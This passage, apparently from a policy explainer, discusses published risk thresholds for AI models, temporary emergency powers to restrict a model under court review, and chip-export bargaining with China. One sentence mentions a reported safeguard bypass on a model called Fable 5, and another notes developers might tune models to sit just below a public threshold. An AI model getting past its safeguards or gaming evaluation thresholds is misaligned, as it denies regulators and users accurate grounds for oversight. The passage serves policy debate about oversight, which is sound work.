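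Published criteria would not end all disputes. Lifland thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because the science of measuring AI risk is still immature. Developers might also design models to fall just below a public threshold, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. Officials would need the power to designate a model that was dangerous despite a low score, and should have to explain their decision.

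**Limits on emergency orders.** The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. A judge can examine classified evidence in private, so court review does not have to reveal a weakness to attackers.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls for options between those two extremes. For example, the Commerce Department could have asked Anthropic to disable Fable 5's security functions for most users while testers examined the reported bypass. That would have helped only if Anthropic could separate those functions from ordinary programming, which is difficult.

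Congress could make a chip ban something China can bargain over by letting the president suspend part of it if inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to an agreed limit on AI development. Inspectors would need to know where large numbers of chips were, and the location checks in the Chip Security Act could help. But those checks would cover only exported American chips, so inspectors would need Beijing's cooperation to count the ones Huawei makes.
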